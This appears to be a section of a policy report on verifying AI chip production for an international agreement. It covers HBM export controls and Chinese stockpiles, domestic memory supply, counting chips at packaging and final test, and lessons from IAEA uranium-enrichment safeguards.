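The US government had signalled for nine months that it would restrict HBM sales to China. It announced the controls on 2 December 2024, in BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule took effect that day, but exporters did not have to comply with the HBM controls until 31 December. The rule also applies to HBM made abroad with American technology, so it covers the Korean suppliers.

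The controls cover any stack with more than 2 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per square millimetre of area, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. A typical HBM2E stack carries 410 to 460 gigabytes per second on about 121 mm², or 3.4 to 3.8 per square millimetre. The rule therefore covers the older HBM2E that Huawei used, as well as newer types.

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) report in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis article, that Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to China in the month before compliance began. They put Samsung's total shipments to China at 11.4 million stacks and the total from all suppliers at 13 million. At eight stacks per chip, 13 million would supply 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. Grunewald and Akula also arrive at 13 million, but by adding 6 million earlier Samsung stacks to the 7 million. This agreement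 is weak evidence for the figure, because SemiAnalysis had already published it in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* and later writers probably drew on it.

The figure of 1.6 million chips also assumes that every package works. Grunewald and Akula assume elsewhere that only 70% of Chinese packages work, and at that rate 13 million stacks would make about 1.1 million 910Cs.

Huawei's output offers a more independent check on the total of 13 million stacks. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Those chips contain at least 7.9 million stacks. At a 70% packaging yield, making them would have used about 11.2 million, leaving 1.8 million for other Chinese buyers such as Baidu. The total fits Patel and colleagues' forecast that China would run short of foreign HBM by the end of 2025. It also fits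 a report by the think tank CSIS, summarised by TrendForce, that Huawei believed its stored HBM would last a full year.

*Export Controls and HBM* (Wang, 2024) gives a very different estimate. It puts Chinese AI chips at only 1% of world HBM consumption in 2024, while China provided 20% of Samsung's HBM revenue. Stockpiling explains part of the gap, because stockpiled memory has been bought but not yet consumed. But the 1% figure is probably too low even for consumption. One percent of an $18 billion market is $180 million, and the memory in 507,000 Ascend 910Bs would have cost about $400 million to $500 million at $12 to $15 a gigabyte.

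World supply data don't show the stockpiling very clearly. Epoch AI values the 7 million stacks at $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion, assuming that most held 16 gigabytes. For the last quarter of 2024, Epoch AI could not assign $2.65 billion of HBM, or 36% of supply, to the four American designers in its model, and it interprets much of this as Chinese stockpiling. Yet the unassigned share had been at least 32% all year. The unassigned amount grew by only about $1 billion from the third quarter to the fourth, less than the December shipments alone should have added. The fall in the unassigned share to 15% in the next quarter is stronger evidence that a large buyer had left the market. Epoch AI advises trusting its annual totals more than its quarterly figures.

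### After the deadline

HBM continued to reach China through a gap in the controls, which covered loose stacks but not memory already joined to a processor. Several Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung HBM loosely to very simple chips, and Chinese buyers could separate the two on arrival. Patel and colleagues name CoAsia Electronics and Faraday as suppliers and believe this trade has stopped, because the companies' revenue returned to normal. A count that recorded those stacks as "packaged" would have lost track of them, so inspectors would have to check that each package contained a real AI chip.

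The American rules already include a small material balance for HBM. BIS's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* lets suppliers send some slower stacks to packaging plants in China without a licence. Unless the plant belongs to a company from the United States or certain partner countries, it must return the finished chips to the supplier. The supplier must then confirm that the chips contain as many HBM units as it sent. If the numbers differ by more than 1%, the supplier must resolve the discrepancy before shipping anything more to those involved, or report to BIS within 60 days.

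For a million stacks, a 1% tolerance would allow 10,000 to go missing, enough for 1,250 chips with eight stacks each. A stricter limit would be hard to apply because Epoch AI estimates that mature packaging lines lose 1–5% of packages, so ordinary scrap could exceed the limit even at a plant that diverted nothing. The supplier would also have to account for the failed packages.

### Chinese production in late 2026

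With foreign HBM restricted, the number of AI chips that China can make depends increasingly on domestic memory. At the start of 2026, CXMT, the country's largest DRAM maker, was producing HBM2, which Korean companies first made in 2016. By August it had begun making HBM3E in small quantities, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. In late October Reuters reported that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected limited production within two months. Only 20–30% of its output worked, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and in tests its HBM3E performed more like the previous generation, HBM3.

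Forecasts for 2026 had differed widely. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. Grunewald and Akula expected Chinese companies to make 7 million "dies", enough for 600,000 chips. Their figures are consistent only if "dies" means stacks. At eight stacks per chip and a 70% packaging yield, 7 million stacks would supply about 610,000 chips, whereas 7 million single memory dies would supply fewer than 80,000. Read this way, their forecast is 3.5 times as many stacks as Patel and colleagues expected.

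Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report carried in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025). They would need 4.8 million HBM stacks with no losses, or 6.9 million at a 70% yield. Later news supports the lower forecast for domestic supply, since no Chinese maker had HBM in volume production by 25 November 2026, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026).

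But Huawei was already shipping memory that it called its own, without naming the manufacturer. It had announced this "proprietary" HBM in September 2025, and Grunewald and Akula thought that CXMT, or Huawei with partners, might make it. The memory could also come from old stock, smuggled stacks or an unidentified production line. An outside monitor could therefore count the stacks in Huawei's chips without knowing which factory to inspect.

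CXMT's total wafer output would not be enough to work out how much HBM it makes. Its capacity grew from 100,000 wafers a month at the start of 2024 to 290,000 at the end of 2025, according to CRN Asia's *China's memory makers are playing a long game and it's working*. If CXMT used a tenth of that capacity for HBM and a quarter of the possible eight-die stacks worked, it would make about 5.7 million stacks a year, enough for about 700,000 910Cs before packaging losses. A shift of that size would be hard to detect in its DRAM sales.

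Inspectors would have to watch the TSV and stacking steps, which in China may take place at other companies. The packaging firms JCET and Tongfu are building capacity for these steps. The foundry XMC planned an HBM packaging line for about 3,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*. Even a line that small could produce up to 2.4 million eight-die stacks a year at perfect yield. Outsiders also can't gain much control by restricting the tools, because Chinese firms already sell their own machines for etching TSVs. Zakaria expects China to face harder limits with HBM4E, which needs finer memory circuits and more advanced base dies than China can readily make without EUV machines.

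### AI chips that do without HBM

A count of HBM misses any AI chip that uses a different type of memory. Some of these chips use GDDR, the memory in graphics cards, or LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones. Others keep all their data in SRAM, a very fast memory built into the logic die.

The main drawback of GDDR and LPDDR is their lower speed. When a language model answers a single user, the chip must read nearly all of the model's parameters from memory for each token (a word or part of a word). A model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second, so it can produce at most 48 tokens a second. Nvidia's L40S has 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 and reads 0.86 terabytes per second. Holding the model would take two of them, which together could produce at most 25 tokens a second. Huawei's Atlas 300I Duo, a card with 96 gigabytes of LPDDR4X,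 could produce about six.

Operators can make up some of this loss by answering many users at once, since one reading of the parameters then serves them all. Even so, Patel and colleagues judge both types too slow for training leading models by reinforcement learning or serving them on a large scale. They are more useful for reading long prompts, which takes much computation but relatively little memory traffic. In September 2025 Nvidia announced a chip for this purpose, the Rubin CPX, with 128 gigabytes of GDDR7. Qualcomm's AI200 uses LPDDR because it is cheap enough to put 768 gigabytes on one card.

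SRAM is faster than HBM but takes up far more space. The first chip from Groq, an American designer, holds only 230 megabytes, so the 70-gigabyte model would need more than 300 of them. Training needs even more memory, because a common method stores about 16 bytes for each parameter. The same model would then take up 1.1 terabytes, enough to fill 14 H100s or nearly 4,900 Groq chips. Cerebras, another American company, avoids some of this problem by making one chip from an entire wafer. Its WSE-3 holds 44 gigabytes of SRAM, and it can train larger models by streaming their parameters from separate memory units.

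Demand for SRAM chips is growing. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in December 2025, in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion, and the following month OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras over several years. At roughly 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100-equivalents, that is about 750,000 H100-equivalents, or less than 4% of the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025. It is harder to say whether these chips are gaining market share, because the whole market is growing so fast and Epoch AI's sales data leave out Groq and Cerebras.

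The HBM shortage gives designers a reason to look for substitutes, and a treaty that counted only HBM would give them another. Inspectors would have to go to the logic fab to find chips that don't use HBM. A Cerebras wafer is easy to recognize, but Groq's first chip was made on a 14-nanometre line at GlobalFoundries, so a monitor who watched only TSMC's most advanced fabs would have missed it.

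## Counting at packaging and final test

An inspector at a packaging plant could count finished AI chips without having to estimate die yields or work out which wafers carry AI designs.

### How CoWoS works

TSMC starts with a separate wafer of interposers, which contain wiring but no processors. Machines set logic dies that passed the wafer test next to HBM stacks on this wafer, and thousands of tiny solder bumps connect them to the wiring below. This is the "chip on wafer" part of the name CoWoS. TSMC then fills the gaps with a moulding compound, thins the wafer and saws it into pieces, each with its own dies and memory. In the "on substrate" part, each piece goes onto an organic base, a kind of small circuit board that connects it to the server.

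The H100 uses CoWoS-S, in which the interposer is a single piece of silicon. SemiAnalysis explained before the Blackwell launch that large pieces of silicon are hard to handle and that yields fall as the pieces get larger. Blackwell chips therefore use CoWoS-L, an organic wiring layer with small silicon bridges where the dies need dense connections. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) describes this method in a chip taken from a Supermicro server.

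### Packages per wafer

The interposer has to hold all the dies and memory stacks, so its size determines how many packages fit on a wafer. A B300 has two 800 mm² dies and eight 121 mm² stacks, which need an interposer of about 2,800 mm² with a tenth added for gaps. A square grid on a 300 mm wafer has room for 16 interposers of that size. The table uses the same method for the H100, which has space for a sixth stack that the standard version leaves blank. TSMC states larger interposer sizes as multiples of the reticle, the 858 mm² exposure limit.

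| Package | Interposer area | Packages per wafer | Compute dies | HBM stacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | about 1,700 mm² | 29 | 1 | 5 |
| Nvidia B300 | about 2,800 mm² | 16 | 2 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin (5.5 reticles) | about 4,700 mm² | 9 | 2 | 8 |
| Largest package planned for 2028 (14 reticles) | about 12,000 mm² | 2 or 3 | about 10 | 20 |

These are estimates, and a rectangular interposer can change the result by one or two. *From Sand to Superintelligence*, a set of study cards on AI hardware, is the source for the Rubin's area. It also puts the H100's interposer at 2,500 mm², which would leave room for only 21 per wafer instead of 29. So outsiders who know the number of packaging wafers can still be wrong about the number of chips by more than a quarter. An inspector could find the correct number per wafer by looking at one wafer.

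A million B300s need about 64,000 packaging wafers at a 97% yield, compared with 47,000 logic wafers. A packaging wafer holds 16 B300s but only nine Rubins, so TSMC would have to process 78% more wafers to make the same number of Rubins. Growth in packaging capacity therefore overstates growth in the number of chips. The number of chips can in turn understate growth in computing power, since a package planned for 2028 would hold five times as many compute dies as a B300.

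Yield is a much smaller source of error here than at the logic fab. Epoch AI assumes that 95–99% of CoWoS-S packages work. CoWoS-L started lower, but a mask change fixed the main problem by late 2024, and Epoch AI's model keeps its yield slightly below that of CoWoS-S through 2025. In May 2026 TSMC announced yields above 98% for its 5.5-reticle packages (Chang and Chao, *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium*, 2026). Three months later Jun He, TSMC's vice president for packaging, said that yields were consistently above 98% for several customers' products and as high as 99% for some (TrendForce, *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield*, 2026). It is unclear whether these figures include packages that fail the final test. Even so, assuming a packaging yield of 99% instead of 95% raises the estimated number of chips by only about 4%, whereas assuming a die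 yield of 85% instead of 50% raises it by 70%.

### How much TSMC can package

TSMC does not disclose its CoWoS capacity. When asked in July 2026 how much the company spends on packaging, chief executive C.C. Wei repeated only that packaging, testing, mask making and other items together take 10–20% of the capital budget (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). That is $6 billion to $13 billion. Outsiders rely on analysts and equipment suppliers instead. The figures below for 2023 to 2025 are those Epoch AI uses.

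| End of year | TSMC's CoWoS capacity (wafers per month) |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 | 88,000–140,000 (forecasts) |
| 2027 | 200,000–260,000 (reported plans and hopes) |

The forecasts for the end of 2026 have risen. In June 2025 the Taiwanese trade newspaper DIGITIMES expected 88,000 wafers a month, and Epoch AI's range is 90,000 to 110,000. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) gave 120,000 to 140,000 in June 2026. A month later, a DIGITIMES story reposted by Eastmoney as *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026) reported that TSMC had planned for 110,000 but would end the year above 130,000. The most recent figure is 130,000, from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026).

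The later forecasts are probably better, because they drew on suppliers who could see which machines TSMC had ordered. But they may share the same few sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The gap between 90,000 and 130,000 wafers a month equals 640,000 Blackwell-sized packages, or 360,000 Rubin-sized ones.

For 2027, Eastmoney reports a target of about 200,000 wafers a month and says some in the market hope for 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of the year. AsiaAI.FYI gives 260,000 as a plan for 2028. TSMC has published only a growth rate, which TrendForce reported as more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027. At 80% a year, capacity grows about 19-fold in five years, so 200,000 wafers a month in 2027 implies about 10,600 in 2022, which fits the estimates for 2023 reasonably well.

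Capacity also differs from output. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 377,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, about 59% of capacity, which puts total capacity at about 640,000 wafers. The four leading American designers used nearly all of it in the first quarter, but only 83–86% in each of the next three, after TSMC added capacity. The remaining 13% for the year is about 83,000 wafers, enough for 1.3 million Blackwell-sized packages. Some of that capacity went to other designers' AI chips and some went unused, but outsiders cannot tell how much went to each.

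A small part of the packaging work is for processors other than AI chips. Morgan Stanley expects demand for ordinary processors that support AI agents to raise AMD's use of CoWoS in 2027 (Yang, 2026, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*). An inspector could usually recognise these packages because they lack HBM, but someone who multiplied the number of wafers by packages per wafer would count them as AI chips.

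### Final test and the serial number

Final test is the first time anyone runs the finished package as a whole. A tester supplies power, runs test programs at several temperatures, checks each HBM stack, and measures speed and power use. The manufacturer then grades the package and can permanently switch off faulty blocks by blowing tiny fuses in the die. A count before testing and grading would give the number of packages, while a count afterwards can also give the number of each model.

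Counting testers gives a rough check on the total number of packages. If a test took half an hour and a tester handled one package at a time, each tester could process at most about 17,500 packages a year, so a million packages a year would need at least 57 testers. If a plant had many more testers than its declared output required, its operator would have to explain why. Wei said in July that some products now needed more testers and that testers were in short supply, so there may be little spare capacity at present.

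Fuses can also store an identifier. Manufacturers commonly record in them a die's production batch, wafer and position on the wafer, which would let an inspector trace a finished chip back to the logic fab's records. Nvidia also gives each H100 its own secret key so customers can check remotely that it is genuine. A B300's entry in a register should list the identifiers of both dies, along with the package's serial number, model, test date and first buyer.

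Inspectors can use such a register to detect problems that a total would miss. Suppose an owner declares 10,000 chips at two sites but secretly sells 1,000 of them. After inspectors have counted the chips at the first site, the owner moves another 1,000 from there to the second, so the inspectors count the right number at both. If they recorded identifiers, they would find the same 1,000 chips twice and know exactly which ones were missing. They could also detect an owner replacing new chips with the same number of older ones. A chip with no entry in the register would be evidence of undeclared production, or of a factory that had left chips out of its records.

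A manufacturer could hide chips by testing them without entering them in the register, so inspectors would still have to compare the number of entries with the number of packages leaving the building. An identifier in a chip's fuses is very hard to change, unlike a printed label, which anyone can move to another chip. However, reading the fuses usually requires switching the chip on.

### Rejects and leftover dies

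At a 98% yield, a plant that starts 1,020,000 packages produces about 1,000,000 good ones and 20,000 rejects. Some rejects would still be useful, although Epoch AI's model treats them as scrap. A B300 with one dead HBM stack has seven others, totaling 252 gigabytes, and could run AI models if its owner found a way to work around the fault. If half the rejects were usable, they would fill two clusters of 5,000 chips each.

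Inspectors would need to treat a reject as a chip until someone destroys it. The plant would enter each one in the register, keep it in locked storage, and crush it in front of an inspector or a camera. Without these steps, a plant with a 98% yield could report 95% and keep 30,000 good packages out of every million it started.

Company accounts are a poor substitute for inspecting scrapped chips, because a company can write down the value of chips that still exist. In the second quarter of 2025, AMD wrote $800 million off the value of its MI308X chips because export controls had blocked their sale to China. It reversed $360 million of the write-down later that year, after it received licences and sold some of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that the same controls left Nvidia with 600,000 to 700,000 finished H20s, another model for China. A count at final test would have included those H20s,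 which analysts working only from sales would have missed.

Good dies that never reach a package need similar treatment. They are small, they keep for years, and another company can package them, as Huawei did with the dies that TSMC made for Sophgo. The accounts for one packaging line would be

good dies received = dies in good packages + dies in rejects + dies in stock + unexplained difference.

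Suppose the plant in the example received 2,100,000 dies and put two in each package. Good packages would contain 2,000,000 dies and rejects 40,000, so inspectors would expect to find the other 60,000 in storage. Such stocks can be large. Epoch AI assumes that about 30% of Nvidia's unfinished AI chips in January 2026 had not yet reached packaging. When a designer stops making a model, the plant would have to destroy the remaining dies or keep them under seal.

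### Packaging outside TSMC

TSMC's lead in advanced packaging is shrinking, partly because it cannot meet demand. Wei said in July that a shortage of packaging capacity was limiting customers' growth. Jun He said in August that TSMC was "getting very close" to meeting demand, but in October TSMC was reportedly considering raising CoWoS prices by up to 20%, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

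Much of the overflow goes to specialist packaging and testing companies. The largest is ASE of Taiwan, whose orders are rising because of TSMC's shortfall, according to Zeng (2026). ASE's subsidiary SPIL has a licence for CoWoS-S and the equipment to package chips like the H100, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shifts to CoWoS-L packaging for Blackwell GPU production ramp-up*. AsiaAI.FYI reports that customers are also turning to Amkor, an American packaging company, and to the Taiwanese foundry UMC.

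TrendForce's June report estimated new capacity at packaging companies other than TSMC at 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, in addition to TSMC's 120,000 to 140,000. That would give them about 30% of the total. The total may count some work twice, because TSMC can do the "chip on wafer" step and send the pieces to another company for the rest. A register would avoid double counting if it recorded each package only once, at final test. Testing may happen at yet another company, such as Taiwan's King Yuan Electronics.

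Intel's method, EMIB, makes wafer counts less useful. Intel embeds small silicon bridges in the organic substrate, so there is no interposer wafer to count. The newest version, EMIB-T, supports packages larger than six reticles, according to TrendForce's August report. DIGITIMES (2026) reported in September that Google planned to use EMIB-T for a TPU due by the end of 2027, but was considering CoWoS as a backup because of poor substrate yields. Chang and Chao cite a reported yield of about 90% for EMIB-T. At that rate, a million good chips would come with about 111,000 rejects, more than five times as many as at 98%. Wei welcomed the competition, because chips that Intel packages can still contain dies from TSMC. A monitor would have to follow those dies from one company to the other.

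TSMC also plans to build packages on rectangular panels because round wafers waste space when packages are large (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026, *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects*). Three 14-reticle packages, for example, would cover only about half of a wafer. The company plans pilot production in mid-2027 and full production in 2028 or 2029. Its suppliers are under a gag order (Chen, 2026, *TSMC fast-tracks CoPoS*), so outsiders may find the change harder to follow. Inspectors who counted finished packages could keep using the same method.

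In China, companies including SJ Semiconductor, JCET and Tongfu offer packaging similar to CoWoS. At 20 packages per wafer and a 70% yield, packaging the 653,000 Huawei Ascend 910Cs that Patel and colleagues estimated for 2025 would take fewer than 4,000 wafers a month, about 3% of TSMC's expected CoWoS capacity at the end of 2026. A line of that size could fit in a fairly small plant.

Packaging lines are also easier to build than fabs. They don't need EUV machines, which cost more than $150 million each, according to TrendForce. Packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive (Chen 2026, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*), while a new fab takes two to four years. A hidden packaging line would still need logic dies and HBM, so it would be most useful to someone who already had an uncounted supply of both.

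Jun He said in August that TSMC had ten advanced packaging facilities. ASE, Amkor, Intel, Samsung and the Chinese companies might add another ten to twenty, at a rough guess, and independent test houses would add more. The total would probably exceed the number of relevant fabs, which Scher and Thiergart put at fewer than 20. The total will keep growing, because TSMC is building 13 more leading-edge and packaging plants in Taiwan and plans packaging plants in Arizona. Some wafers from Arizona still go to Taiwan for packaging, so for now a single chip's records can begin in one country and end in another.

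## How uranium enrichment plants are accounted for, and what carries over to chips

For decades, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have tracked uranium from plant to plant and across borders to check that countries do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons. Enrichment plants are the closest parallel to chip fabs because there are few of them, their owners guard the technology closely, and the same machines can do permitted or forbidden work.

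### What an enrichment plant does

Only 0.711% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 3–5%, and a bomb typically needs about 90%. To raise the share, a plant warms uranium hexafluoride into a gas and spins it in centrifuges so that the heavier molecules move outward. One centrifuge separates very little, so the plant pipes many together in a cascade, which splits the feed into enriched product and depleted "tails". Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 counts as low-enriched, and the rest as high-enriched. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* points out that centrifuges can make both.

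The industry measures a plant's capacity in separative work units:

work = *P*·V(*x*ₚ) + *T*·V(*x*ₜ) − *F*·V(*x*_f), where V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)).

*P*, *T* and *F* are the kilograms of uranium in the product, tails and feed, and each *x* is the fraction of uranium-235 in the corresponding stream. With product at 4.5% and tails at 0.25%, making a kilogram of product takes 9.2 kg of natural uranium and 6.9 units of work. A plant with a capacity of one million units a year therefore takes in about 1,340 tonnes of uranium, containing 9.5 tonnes of uranium-235, and makes 146 tonnes of product. Large commercial plants are several times this size.

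### Keeping the account

Inspectors first divide the plant into material balance areas. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* (2019), a guide for plant designers, defines these as areas where everything that enters, leaves or is present can be measured. The storage and shipping yard is usually one area and the cascades another. Uranium moves between them in steel cylinders. With standard cylinder sizes, the example plant would receive about 160 cylinders of feed a year and fill about 95 with product and 140 with tails.

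To work out how much uranium-235 a cylinder holds, the operator needs the weight of its contents, the fraction that is uranium and the fraction of the uranium that is uranium-235. Inspectors pick cylinders at random and repeat the measurements. They can use the operator's scale after testing it with weights that they keep under seal. A portable radiation detector quickly shows whether a cylinder declared full is empty. Only precise weighing and laboratory analysis of samples will show that an operator has repeatedly taken very small amounts.

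The IAEA aims to have every shipment available for checking and to check at least 20% of the flow. If an operator had falsified two of the 95 product cylinders, a random 20% sample would have only a 36% chance of including at least one of them. But the customer also measures what it receives, and the IAEA compares the customer's figures with the sender's. Some plants also use an electronic "mailbox", where the operator records each cylinder soon after filling it. The operator cannot change the entry afterwards and keeps the cylinder in a set place for an agreed time. Inspectors can then arrive unannounced and check cylinders against entries the operator has already made.

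Once a year the operator takes a physical inventory, and inspectors verify it. Stopping the centrifuges would cost too much, so the plant keeps running while inspectors check the cylinders connected to it or watch the operator swap them for ones already checked. Some uranium also sticks to the inside of pipes and equipment, where it is hard to measure. The inventory then closes the balance:

MUF = *PB* + *X* − *Y* − *PE*.

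MUF, or "material unaccounted for", is the nuclear term for the unexplained difference. *PB* is the stock at the start of the period, *X* is what came in, *Y* is what went out, and *PE* is the stock at the end. If the example plant began the year with 2,000 kg of uranium-235, received 9,540 kg, shipped 9,500 kg in product and tails, and ended with 2,010 kg, its MUF would be 30 kg. Inspectors also calculate a separate balance for total uranium.

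### How large a loss the account can reveal

Whether 30 kg matters depends on how much uranium a weapon needs and how accurate the measurements are. The IAEA's benchmark for a weapon is the "significant quantity", which its 2022 safeguards glossary defines as roughly the amount that might be enough for a nuclear explosive, allowing for manufacturing losses. It is 25 kg of uranium-235 in high-enriched uranium and 75 kg in low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment before it is useful in a weapon. A full product cylinder at 4.5% enrichment contains slightly less than 75 kg of uranium-235.

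For the second, the glossary gives 0.2% as the expected error (one standard deviation) in closing an enrichment plant's material balance. This standard dates from the 1970s and the IAEA has never revised it, so a modern plant may do better. It is separate from the agency's target values, which apply to single measurements, such as one weighing, and appear in *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022).

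For the example plant, 0.2% of 9,540 kg gives a standard deviation of 19 kg. The IAEA usually treats a MUF as significant only if it exceeds two or three standard deviations, which here means 38 or 57 kg, so measurement error could easily explain a MUF of 30 kg.

The targets in safeguards studies are often a 95% chance of detecting a loss and a 5% chance of a false alarm. To keep false alarms to 5%, inspectors set the alarm threshold at 1.645 standard deviations above zero. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss must be another 1.645 standard deviations above that threshold, so the smallest loss they can reliably detect is about 3.3 standard deviations.

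| Capacity (separative work units a year) | Uranium-235 received | Standard deviation of MUF | Smallest loss detected 95% of the time | In significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 9.5 tonnes | 19 kg | 63 kg | 0.8 |
| 2 million | 19 tonnes | 38 kg | 126 kg | 1.7 |
| 5 million | 48 tonnes | 95 kg | 314 kg | 4.2 |

The balance can thus reveal the loss of one significant quantity only at plants of up to about 1.2 million units. At the largest plant in the table, the same alarm rule would catch a 75 kg loss about 20% of the time. More weighings help only up to a point, because random errors tend to cancel out but the error from a scale that consistently reads slightly high does not.

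An operator could exploit this by taking uranium, recording everything else accurately and hoping that the loss looks like measurement error. The IAEA calls this "diversion into MUF". The operator could instead falsify the records to show that the missing uranium is still in its cylinder. The records would then balance, and inspectors would have to measure that cylinder to discover the loss.

### Three violations and their counterparts in a fab

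Material accounting cannot detect extra production if the operator records neither the feed nor the product. To make an extra 75 kg of uranium-235 in 4.5% product, the example plant would need 1.1% of its yearly capacity and about 15 tonnes of undeclared natural uranium, which fits in two feed cylinders. The operator could also enrich uranium further than declared. Making 25 kg of uranium-235 in 90% enriched uranium from natural uranium takes roughly 5,800 units of enrichment work, which the plant can do in about two days, although the operator would first have to rearrange the cascades.

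Inspectors therefore need to see the cascade halls, where the centrifuges are. Governments and inspectorates argued over access to such sensitive areas for more than a decade, according to *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017), a history of the talks that produced the first standard approach. That approach, from the early 1980s, lets inspectors enter the halls a limited number of times without advance notice. They look for rearranged pipes, added valves and places where someone could feed in or withdraw gas. The guide for designers suggests fixed inspection routes that hide the centrifuge technology but leave the pipes visible.

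Inspectors also measure enrichment through the walls of the pipes that carry gas out of the cascades. Since 1996 they have wiped surfaces in the halls to collect tiny particles, which can show that a plant has enriched uranium beyond its declared limit.

Each violation has a counterpart in chip production:

| At an enrichment plant | Main measures | At a chip plant | Possible measures |
|---|---|---|---|
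| Removing declared uranium | Weighing, sampling and the yearly balance | Removing declared dies or packages | Counts and serial numbers |
| Making extra product from undeclared feed | Unannounced visits, cameras and seals | Running undeclared wafers on a declared line | Unannounced visits and checks of machine records |
| Enriching beyond the declared level | Enrichment readings and particle samples | Making a more capable chip than declared | Mask records and tests of finished chips |

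The third violation could take two forms in a fab. The operator could make AI chips and declare them as phone processors, or declare a chip as a cut-down model but leave all its processing blocks switched on. In either case the declared number of wafers would be correct.

Detection also has to come in time. *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) gives the usual goals as detecting the diversion of 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched or natural uranium within a year, and the production of 25 kg of uranium-235 in high-enriched uranium within a month. Turning low-enriched uranium into weapon parts would take an estimated three to twelve months, and turning pure high-enriched compounds into them would take one to three weeks.

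A similar calculation for chips suggests that a yearly inventory would be too slow. New chips take about three months to go into operation. If an H100 sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 5,000 diverted H100s could then complete a training run of 10^25 operations in 58 days. Inspectors would have about five months to detect the diversion before the run ended.

### Where chips are easier and where they are harder

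Finished chips are much easier to account for than gas. The IAEA distinguishes plants that handle loose material from places that hold only whole items, such as the fuel assemblies at a reactor. Where there are only items, MUF should be zero, and inspectors investigate any other result as a possible mistake or diversion. A warehouse of AI chips belongs in this category. Its records could contain errors, but a large stock would not create measurement error that could hide a theft.

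Sampling is also cheaper. The IAEA estimates the number of items to check as

*n* = *N*(1 − *β*^(1/*D*)),

where *N* is the number of items, *β* is the acceptable chance of missing the diversion, and *D* is the number of missing items that would add up to the amount of concern. For a 95% chance of finding an empty cylinder among the 95 product cylinders, when two are empty, inspectors would have to check 74. If 5,000 of a million declared chips were missing, they would need to look for only about 600. A significant quantity of uranium fits in two cylinders, whereas a worrying number of chips leaves thousands of gaps in the list.

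The comparison is less favourable for chips inside the fab. Nearly all the uranium that enters an enrichment plant comes out again, so the 0.2% error comes mostly from instruments, which inspectors can test. A fab may reject 15–50% of its large logic dies. Inspectors can count the failed dies, which still exist, but the loss becomes a measurement error if they accept the fab's own figure for scrap instead.

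The IAEA's glossary warns of "MUF tuners", entries such as discarded material that an operator can adjust until the balance looks right. The 1970s standards allow an error of 4% for scrap stores and 25% for waste stores, compared with 0.2% for the enrichment plant. In a chip plant, where scrap is a much larger share of output, false scrap figures would probably be the easiest way to make the books balance.

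Inspectors also have to keep up with chip designs, which change every year or two, and each new design may need a new test. By contrast, a detector from the 1990s can still identify uranium-235 because its radiation signature does not change. Chips also leave no telltale particles, so inspectors cannot wipe a surface at a chip plant and find out months later what the plant has made.

The significant quantity would be the hardest part to copy for chips. It is approximate, but it rests on physics, because a bomb needs a minimum amount of uranium. Fewer chips, by contrast, can usually do the same computation more slowly. The training run that takes 5,000 H100s 58 days would take 1,000 of them about 290 days, and better algorithms would shorten both times. Researchers have not settled on a number, and Scher and Thiergart alone considered both 5,000 and 50,000 chips. Any limit would also have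 to specify the chips' computing power.

An old gap in the count matters less for AI chips than for uranium, because chips lose most of their importance within several years as faster ones replace them. Uranium-235 has a half-life of 700 million years, so material that goes missing today could still go into a weapon decades from now. The IAEA therefore adds up MUF over several years to look for a trend. At the example plant, the standard deviation of a ten-year total would be about 60 kg if the yearly errors were independent, and 190 kg if the same bias recurred every year.

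Fabs could also protect trade secrets the way nuclear safeguards do. Under standard safeguards agreements, a country may draw a special balance area around a commercially sensitive step. Inspectors then measure what enters and leaves without studying the process inside. A fab could treat its lithography and etching lines this way, as long as inspectors could still make sure no wafers entered or left by another route.

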